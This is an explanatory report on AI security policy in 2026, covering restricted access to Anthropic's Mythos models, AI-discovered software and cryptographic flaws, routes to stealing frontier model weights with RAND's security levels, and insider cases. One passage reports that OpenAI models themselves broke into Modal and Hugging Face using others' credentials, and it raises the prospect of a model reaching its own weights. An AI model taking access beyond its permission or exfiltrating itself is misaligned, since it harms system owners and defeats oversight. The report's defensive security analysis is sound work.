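A small group is easier to check, but it leaves out most of the people who defend computer systems. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. It also predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. If so, Glasswing partners' head start could end as early as December 2026.

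Anthropic said in the same announcement that it did not yet have safeguards good enough to offer such abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Fable 5 reached the public a week later with strict filters, while Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 went only to small groups of vetted organisations.

### Every partner is another way in

Even a partner that vetting has shown to be honest may have an intruder on its network. In April, unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos through an outside vendor's systems, according to a letter from House members published by the Office of Rep. Latta. The press report they cite appeared on 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced the model. As the members noted, the intruders did not steal the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

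The risk grows with the number of partners. If in a given year each partner independently has a 1 percent chance of letting an intruder reach the model, the chance of at least one intrusion is about 40 percent with 50 partners and about 87 percent with 200. In practice partners share vendors, so one breach could also expose several at once.

Each new Glasswing partner must meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the June announcement doesn't list those requirements. The House members said any such programme should settle who is eligible, which uses it permits, how outside vendors secure their systems, what users must do with the flaws they find, and how quickly the developer can revoke access. They also wanted monitoring for abuse that protects users' privacy.

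To investigate a breach like the one in April, a developer would need records of which account sent each request, where it came from, and what the model did in response. Those records may describe thousands of unfixed flaws, so a thief who couldn't get the model might steal the records instead.

### Which parts of government could use Mythos

Officials worried about not getting access to the models as well as about misuse. The members who wrote about the April incident also cited an Axios report that CISA lacked access to Mythos. They asked the administration to make sure CISA and other relevant agencies got such tools.

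The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, this kept the department from using Mythos to test its own systems, although Microsoft, Cisco and other companies close to the defence sector could use it on theirs. Members of Congress sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth five questions about this. They pointed out that the department's systems use Linux, in which Mythos had found flaws that could let an attacker take complete control of a machine.

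The White House reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to the model at the end of April, yet Anthropic expanded the programme in June after what it called close collaboration with the government and others. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to shut off Mythos 5 for everyone. A defender who builds a security programme around a restricted model therefore needs continued approval from both the developer and the government.

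### What a small water company gets out of it

Most water companies run software that someone else wrote. If a water company got Mythos and found a flaw in its pump controls, it would usually have to wait for the vendor to write the fix. Giving the model to the vendor is therefore more useful, and the vendor's fix protects every customer that installs the update.

Someone still has to install a patch, often on old equipment that can't be switched off for long. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They mentioned hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The House members asked the government to help operators that have few security staff with patch testing, temporary protection and technical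 advice.

### From discovery to an installed patch

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. The process usually goes like this:

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and reports it privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the software.
2. The maintainers check the report, see whether someone else has already sent it, and judge how serious it is.
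3. They write a fix and test whether it breaks anything else. If other products contain the same code, their makers need time to prepare fixes too.
4. The maintainers release the fix, and the finder publishes the details then or later. Many finders set a deadline, commonly 90 days, to stop maintainers from ignoring them.
5. Users install the fix.

AI has sped up the discovery of flaws much more than the later steps. According to the House members' letter, Anthropic said that more than 99 percent of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched on 7 April. That was the day of the announcement, and many of the reports were probably recent, so the figure is less damning than it sounds. It still shows how much work the maintainers had ahead of them.

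The June figure of 10,000 counts serious flaws that Glasswing's partners had found, so it can't be compared with the April percentage to measure progress. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 had been fixed. It called verifying, disclosing and patching the new bottleneck. At one day per flaw, a single engineer would need about 45 working years to handle them all.

Models can take over part of this work. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos to write patches and to check new code before release, and Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Volunteers still have to review what the model writes, because a faulty patch can break a hospital's software just as an attack can. This review limits how quickly maintainers can accept patches.

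Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. The ExploitBench results suggest that the best models can then often write the exploit.

Representative Josh Gottheimer objected that Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement stopped Glasswing partners from responsibly sharing information about flaws with trusted organisations. He asked the company to cancel those terms and later praised it for acting (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*). Keeping a flaw secret protects users while the maintainers fix it, but a bank that knows its supplier is vulnerable may need to warn other banks.

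### What 35 House members asked the White House to do

On 13 May, lawmakers led by Republican Bob Latta and Democrat Doris Matsui sent a letter about these problems to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Axios' *Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats* (2026) reported 32 signatories, but the published version has 35. They made seven requests and asked for a staff briefing within 30 days and a written reply within 45.

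They mainly asked for a plan to receive, check and prioritise a large number of AI-discovered flaws, with CISA in charge. They also wanted the government to identify the software that the most critical systems depend on, without publishing a list that attackers could use. To help with repairs, they suggested free or cheap early access for open-source maintainers, nonprofit security groups and makers of widely used software.

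Some of their less prominent requests were more original. They asked how many tokens a model uses to find each useful flaw or produce each useful exploit or patch, which would help show whether the model does more for attackers or defenders. They also asked whether the government has the legal power to force a patch on someone else's system when an attack is imminent and ordinary patching isn't feasible. A forced patch could stop an attack from spreading, but an untested one could also shut down the system it was meant to protect.

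They also raised a conflict of interest. American intelligence agencies use software flaws to spy, and the government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The members asked whether AI would overwhelm that process. If companies report thousands of flaws to the government before anyone has patched them, those reports are valuable to the government's hackers as well as its defenders.

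### HAWK and the limits of patching

Most software flaws are programming mistakes. But a weakness in an encryption algorithm affects every program that uses the algorithm, even those written without mistakes. Fixing it means replacing the algorithm, and two computers that communicate both need the new one. The replacement doesn't protect messages that a spy has already recorded.

The first prominent case was easy to resolve. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a website or piece of software is authentic. It was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers, and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a better attack in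 about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage. The researcher working with it was not an expert in HAWK's kind of mathematics.

HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that a certain hidden symmetry in the grid would allow an attack, but they hadn't shown whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's grid. Mythos found one, which reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its original security, and short keys were a large part of its appeal.

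Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, PostQuantum.com reported. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users had to change anything.

Checking such results can take longer than finding them. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it against a weaker version to see whether it recovers the key. On the same day, Anthropic announced a faster attack on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. That attack is far too slow to run, so people had to check the argument itself. Mythos took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident it was right.

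### The weaknesses that nobody will name

On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on structured lattices, the basis of several post-quantum standards. It had given the results to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Their group, CIRG, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need a large quantum computer and more than 2^1000 operations even against the smallest standard versions. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards while designing systems so that their owners can replace an algorithm quickly.

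Two days later, the NSA and two other American agencies gave a vaguer and more worrying warning. They said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA, which both protects sensitive government networks and breaks foreign codes, separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. In its guidance, the agency told them to remove several unapproved methods, some of which are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken those methods, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

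On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks.

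| Finding | Algorithm in use? | Who heard before the public | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | No | HAWK's designers, the US government and industry partners | The full method, with working code |
| Structured lattices, November | Yes | Outside cryptographers and the US government | The full mathematical results |
| Deployed cryptography, December | Yes | The US government | That weaknesses exist, but not where |

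Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. A June executive order gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. The companies know what the weaknesses are, and their deadline is about three years before the government's first one. It would therefore be unwise to read "not an immediate threat" as permission to wait, although the companies may have chosen an earlier date because they find it easier to upgrade.

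Outsiders have had trouble judging the danger. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the week's mixed messages confused even cybersecurity experts, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. According to The Record, Britain's cyber agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was real and saw no immediate threat. That confirmation is useful, but the British government isn't sharing the details either.

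### Should the companies slow this research down?

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause, but says it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency was disputing these reports by 8 December. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a request.

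The case for secrecy is first that algorithms take a long time to replace. A software company can often fix a bug within weeks, but changing encryption across the whole internet may take years, and a published method would help attackers during all that time. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the work from the companies. That fear supports doing less of the research as well as publishing less of it, since nobody can steal results that were never produced. Even announcing that a weakness exists helps attackers a little, because it shows that the search is worth the money.

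Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that companies should be careful about what they disclose but objects to slowing the research. She argues that people trust modern encryption because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

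The December findings support her argument. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so it is likely that a third developer, possibly a foreign one, could do the same. A long American pause would then leave defenders knowing less than attackers. Her argument is weaker against the request the Times described, because a small team could continue the research and the companies could tighten security around a few people more easily than around hundreds.

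If a small team did the work under NSA supervision, fewer people could check difficult results, and the agency might prefer to keep some weaknesses secret for its own code-breaking. The cryptographers who reviewed the November results want the companies to publish more, including which systems they attacked, which held up and how hard they tried to break them. That would help people judge which algorithms to trust, but a complete list of those that held up would also show attackers which had failed.

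## How could a frontier model be stolen, and what would stop it?

There is no public evidence that thieves have broken into a frontier developer and taken the weights of a closed model. A well-run company can probably keep out criminal gangs, but probably not a leading state service that makes the theft a top priority, at least while the model is connected to the internet. Stopping such a service would take specially built data centres, new hardware and government help, and the most detailed plan for this aims for 2028 or 2029.

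### The routes to the weights

Developers can store weights in encrypted form, but a server normally has to decrypt them before it can run the model. A remote attacker will therefore try to get onto an employee's computer, use that person's access to reach more sensitive machines, find an unencrypted copy and send it out unnoticed. The first step can be as ordinary as exploiting out-of-date software. RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, reports that the break-in at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

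Four of RAND's nine families of attack route cover ordinary hacking: running the attacker's own code on a machine, using stolen passwords, breaking the system that checks who may log in, and getting around that system through a wrong setting or a forgotten copy. The other five are:

- attacks on the AI software itself, including attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers;
- eavesdropping, through wiretaps or the faint signals that equipment gives off, and ways into networks that have no internet connection;
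- physical entry, from a planted device to an armed break-in;
- tampering with the equipment, code or services that the developer buys;
- pressure on people, such as bribes, blackmail or placing a spy among the job candidates.

RAND's experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each route against an average technology company. Eight routes were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but open to states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about state methods such as reading leaked signals, which makes the ratings for states less reliable. The ratings also date from 2024, and AI models that can hack have since given weaker attackers some of the skills they lacked.

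### Five levels of protection

RAND used these ratings to build a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, now commonly used to discuss how well developers protect their weights. Each level is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with a second proof of identity, regular updates, access logs |
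| SL2 | Lone professionals, and criminal groups making little effort | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders | Access software that resists copying, approval by several people, supply-chain checks |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Isolated storage, encryption in use, hardware limits on outgoing data |
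| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest state services | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know of flaws that nobody else has found. If each layer had a 20 percent chance of failing, two layers would both fail 4 percent of the time and four would all fail 0.16 percent of the time. These figures hold only if the layers are independent, which they are not if a thief can switch off all four with one administrator's account.

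The levels are guidance for security teams. A company can have most of the SL4 measures and still have its weights stolen through one forgotten copy. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

Some of the requirements in RAND's security levels come from existing government rules. For SL3, RAND asks for the measures in SP 800-171, NIST's guide to protecting sensitive but unclassified government information held by contractors. For SL4, it asks for FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standard security requirements for cloud services. For SL5, it asks for protection equivalent to that given to top-secret intelligence. Officials designed these rules mainly for information that people need to open and read. Hardly anyone needs to read model weights, so developers can restrict access to them in ways that wouldn't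 work for documents.

Other groups have since worked on the top level in more detail. The SL5 Task Force has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It aims to produce a technical roadmap and a standard. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls and builds on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security measures. The current version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which a company has to plan years ahead.

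RAND has also extended its scale beyond weights to algorithmic insights, the know-how that makes training more effective. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five similar levels for protecting this know-how and count 44 ways to steal it. It is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, messages and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation. An insider may also prefer it to the weights, as did a former Google engineer who stole trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

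### What each defence is for

The simplest defence is to keep few copies of the model. A company may guard its main store well but also have copies on a research cluster, in backups and at several cloud hosts, and a thief needs only the worst-guarded one. Keeping fewer copies helps against every kind of attacker and makes the other defences cheaper, because the company has fewer places to protect.

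Requiring a second person to approve any request to move or copy the weights is aimed at insiders and at outsiders who have stolen an employee's login. The thief then needs an accomplice or another stolen account. The protection disappears if the second person approves every request without checking it. In May 2025, Anthropic reported using this control, called two-party authorisation, and limits on outgoing data, among other measures meant to stop non-state attackers.

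Researchers need to run a model far more often than they need to copy its weights. From SL3 upwards, RAND therefore wants staff to access the weights only through software that lets them do their work but makes copying difficult. This also stops a hacker who has taken over a researcher's laptop from simply downloading the weights. The software has to be small and simple, since any flaw in it could expose them.

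Such software could resolve part of a disagreement among RAND's experts about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is limited to the low tens of people, while others thought such a limit unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. If the software works, hundreds of researchers can use a model while only a few administrators can access its weights directly.

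With confidential computing, the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's operating system and administrators can't read, so they stay encrypted everywhere else even while the model is running. This is meant to stop hackers who have taken control of a server, and dishonest staff at the cloud company that owns it, from stealing the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed this was the most promising next step, though the technology wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. The developer still has to trust the chip's maker, and an attacker near the machine may learn something from its timing or power use.

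Isolated networks are mainly a defence against state hackers. An isolated machine is much harder to attack remotely, but staff still have to bring in updates and replacement parts, and RAND includes attacks on isolated networks among its 38 routes to theft. Isolation also conflicts with selling access to a model online. RAND's SL5 therefore makes an exception for models in use by customers, which leaves those copies more exposed than stored ones.

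Supply-chain checks guard against attackers tampering with a product before the developer buys it. At SL3, RAND wants the developer to monitor everything from software to air conditioners. At SL5, it wants the developer to make the critical parts itself or buy them from an extremely reliable source, because a state may be able to plant a weakness in a chip.

Cloud hosts are especially hard suppliers to check because they own the machines that hold the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critique posted online, argues that weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. That is broadly right if the host's staff can read a server's memory. Good confidential computing would make the weights' safety depend less on the host's, but the host would still control physical access to the servers.

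### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Weights are also unusual because the file is so large. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* contrasts them with emails and source code, which are small enough to be stolen quickly. If a developer caps how much data can leave its servers in total, the weights may be safe even from an attacker who controls those servers completely.

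A model with a trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Capping the outbound rate at 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second increases that to 9.3 days, and a cap of 1 megabit per second increases it to 93 days.

A long transfer gives staff time to notice the theft and makes the stolen copy less valuable. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, as AISI estimated in 2026, a thief who needs three months to steal the file loses much of the advantage. RAND wants hardware to enforce the cap on network traffic, since an attacker who controls a server could change a limit set in its software. The cap doesn't stop someone from copying the file to a portable drive, so RAND also wants to keep such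 devices away from the machines.

Compression shortens these times. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) estimates that a thief could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100. Companies that compress a model for their own use need it to run well straight away, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. These factors assume weights that take two bytes each, so for the one-byte example they fall to between 8 and 50.

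| Cap on outgoing data | Full file | 8 times smaller | 50 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 28 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 11.6 days | 1.9 days |

The middle column has better support than the right-hand one. Brown and colleagues shrank a small open model about 16-fold and repaired it with only about 0.01 percent as much data as its original training. The repaired model did almost as well as the original on a test of general knowledge. They based their case for greater compression mostly on how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals, not on repairing and testing those models. Nobody has shown publicly that the method works on a frontier model.

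The time saved matters because a faster theft is more likely to finish before staff notice it. If they have a 5 percent chance of noticing on any given day, a 93-day theft succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, while an 11.6-day theft succeeds about 55 percent of the time.

Brown and colleagues also tested ways to make weights harder to compress or find. They preferred a third idea, a hidden mark in the weights that survives theft fairly well and adds little overhead. The mark helps the developer prove where a suspect model came from, but it can't stop a thief.

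A partial theft may also be enough. Brown and colleagues' results show that a thief can repair a badly degraded copy, although they assume that an incomplete copy is worth far less than a complete one. The thief could also take a different piece from each of many servers, which would get around a cap set separately for each machine. Algorithmic insights take up so little data that they would fit under almost any cap.

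The most awkward problem is legitimate traffic. Suppose a service has 100 million daily users and each receives 5,000 words of text a day, the average that Brown and colleagues assume for text-only use. At six bytes per word, the service sends out three terabytes a day, three times the size of the file. That requires an average of about 280 megabits per second, so a cap of 10 megabits per second would shut the service down.

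A thief could hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary replies, but would have to collect them through customer accounts. With 20,000 fake accounts at average use, even replies made entirely of stolen data would carry only 0.6 gigabytes a day. At that rate, stealing the full file would take four and a half years, a copy one-eighth the size about seven months, and a copy one-fiftieth the size about a month. Audio and video would make the theft much faster, because half an hour of speech can contain hundreds of times as much data as one account's text for a day.

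Developers can compress their own traffic as well. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more briefly, then encoded them using a language model's word predictions. This reduced the data to about 3 percent of its original size. At that rate, the service with 100 million users would need about 8 megabits per second, which fits under the 10-megabit cap. Customers would get shorter answers, and each reply would need extra computing at both ends.

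Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model sends ten yes-or-no questions to a large one and uses the replies to improve its own answer. Only ten bits have to leave the protected servers for each problem. On the easier tests, the small model then solved between 23 and 72 percent of the problems that it had first got wrong and a larger model had got right. But much of the gain came from giving the small model more time to work on each problem. On one school mathematics test, it solved 23 percent of these problems when the large model answered its questions and 19 percent when it answered them itself.

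RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging. Both views can be right, depending on the model. A cap suits a model that a few hundred employees use for text, and these may include the company's strongest models. Capping a popular product that sends out video is much harder.

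### Thefts, leaks and break-ins so far

None of the 2026 incidents in the table is a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights, and the two older cases are leaks.

| Date | Who lost control of something | What got out |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2026 | Cursor, which makes AI coding software | Control of part of its marketplace, which attackers used to spread a malicious program |
| 24 October 2026 | Fireworks AI, through a cloud provider | Customer data, billing records and datasets |
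| Early October 2026 | Fireworks AI | Passwords and keys, datasets and "incomplete models" |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face and a customer of the cloud platform Modal | Access to their systems, gained by OpenAI's own models |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, through an outside vendor | Use of Claude Mythos Preview, but not its weights |
| January 2024 | Mistral | A model, posted online |
| March 2023 | Meta | A model, posted online |

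The first break-in at Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, comes closest to a theft of weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company linked the intrusion to a criminal group and confirmed that incomplete models were among the material affected in a limited set of accounts. Given Fireworks' business, the models probably belonged to customers who were adapting them for their own use.

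In the second break-in, the attackers came through a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks's development machines, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) reports that a key stolen from Fireworks also gave attackers access to the internal systems and customer data of Cursor, a Fireworks customer.

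The attackers then used a credential from Cursor's systems to replace Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the Cursor marketplace with a malicious copy. The copy stayed up for about 11 hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers to an attempted backdoor, a hidden way into their machines (Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). A similar attack could reach a frontier AI company through a tool that one of its engineers installs, even if the company's servers are well defended.

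OpenAI models, not a human thief, carried out the July break-ins. They gained access to a customer's account on Modal before getting into Hugging Face, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The case is still relevant to theft because a model that can find and use other people's passwords might also be able to reach its own weights.

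Criminals can profit more easily by stealing a company's access to a model and reselling it than by stealing the weights. Google's incident responders call this "LLMJacking". Greig reports that it has cost some victims over $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million before they cut off the access. The thief also gets to use the victim's computing power, whereas someone who steals a trillion-parameter file still needs expensive machines to run it. States can more easily afford those machines, so they have a stronger reason to want the weights. Theft by a state could also take the longest to detect, since RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them.

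### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training a new model on another model's replies, lets a competitor copy part of that model's ability without breaking in. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. RAND lists unauthorised distillation as an attack route, although the copier never gets the original weights.

In February 2026, two months before the White House made a similar accusation against China, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says this broke its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. Outsiders would need Anthropic's account records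 to check who was behind the accounts.

Distillation is hard to stop because the exchanges can be spread across many accounts. The 16 million exchanges averaged about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts, which a busy programmer could easily match. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how much one account can query the model, but 24,000 accounts can stay under almost any limit that ordinary customers would accept. A cap on outgoing data doesn't help much either. If an average reply had 1,000 words, all 16 million would come to about 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of the trillion-parameter file. The developer's best chance is to link the accounts to one another, as it would with a group of hackers.

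Distillation usually produces a worse copy than theft does, and Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the originals. They also cite research that recovered the exact final layer of a commercial model through its API, but that layer is only a small part of the model. For a company that already trains good models, distillation may still be a cheap way to catch up in particular skills such as programming.

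Senators Grassley and Banks asked companies whether they could "robustly secure" their weights against China. A developer could truthfully answer yes while a Chinese competitor was training its own model on millions of replies from the developer's model, a practice called distillation. Officials who care about losing technology therefore need to ask about distillation separately.

### Why the top level takes years

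RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. One difficulty is that a company can't quickly add the necessary protection to an existing data centre. The company needs a building that blocks stray signals, hardware from suppliers it can trust and staff with the right experience. Some of the equipment doesn't exist yet as an ordinary product.

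The target date for SL5 has stayed fairly steady. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said in May 2025 that it aimed to make SL5 available to American AI companies within three years (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). The target in the 2026 standard is 2028 or 2029. Even if the work stays on schedule, SL5 will only be available to companies by then, and they may decide not to pay for it. OpenAI already has a model that it rates Critical for hacking, so at least one very capable model will have weaker protection for some time.

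Governments can do several things that companies can't. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible measures. The respondents rated a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the most important. They also wanted better sharing of information about threats and incidents, which could include giving developers classified intelligence, and public money for protections that no company could justify commercially.

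The group ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from several of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and only a government can carry out its top recommendation. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 study, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes a national sprint to reach SL5.

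Part of the goal may be closer than RAND thought in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concluded that companies could already use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. But it requires fixed software, limited connections and very restricted physical access. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for a mass-market chatbot.

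Many people in the industry worry that this kind of security would slow research too much. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. At SL5, for example, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. If only one company accepts such delays, it could fall behind a less careful competitor, which would then have the strongest model and weaker security. This is a good reason to hold all frontier developers to the same requirements, but not to abandon requirements altogether.

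The experts also disagreed about what the extra effort would achieve. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the second group is right, companies that paid for SL5 would still lose their weights to a sufficiently determined state. Even so, the measures would force that state to spend more and stop many weaker attackers.

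Companies can limit the burden of security by applying the strictest rules only to their most dangerous models. RAND's security levels are meant for work with large trained models, so researchers could still test most new ideas on small ones under ordinary rules. The largest training runs would still be hard to protect because they involve thousands of connected chips and engineers who need to change the code during the run.

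## How do developers guard against insiders, and should nationality matter?

An employee with the right login can skip most of the hacking an outside thief has to do. In April 2026, Senators Grassley and Banks asked nine companies how many people can reach the model weights and how many of them are Chinese nationals, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks. They also asked which roles, if any, the companies close to Chinese nationals, and how they screen and monitor staff in the most sensitive roles. None of the nine companies appears to have published its reply, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards* contains only the letters.

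The number of people with access matters because any of them could steal the model's weights. If 1,000 people can copy the weights and each has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing them in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 63 percent. With 50 people, it is about 5 percent.

The senators asked about "direct or indirect privileged access" to weights and "weight-adjacent assets" without defining either. A company could count only the administrators who can copy the files, or also count everyone who can change the code on the servers that run them. Two companies with similar security might therefore answer 20 and 2,000. The larger figure is plausible, since Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that training takes many teams and leaves many people with access to the weights. The senators' follow-up question about how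 the number has changed over time may be more useful, if the company keeps to one definition.

### The engineer who copied Google's documents

The senators' main example was Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described the chips, network cards and software that Google combines into supercomputers for training AI, but did not include model weights.

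Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors argued that he uploaded more documents whenever investors wanted more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. In December 2023, about 19 months after the first uploads, he downloaded the files to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned from Google.

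His lawyers said he had copied personal notes to remember his work. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone. In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had applied for a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, and prosecutors cited his dealings with state bodies that November. Chhabria had told them at a hearing that it was "too great a leap" to infer from those dealings what Ding had intended the previous spring, Courthouse News reports. But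 the judge saw "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his start-up, according to MLex.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). He also received a fine, which Miller puts at $2,500 and Business Today (2026) at $25,000. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which included five Chinese entities, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

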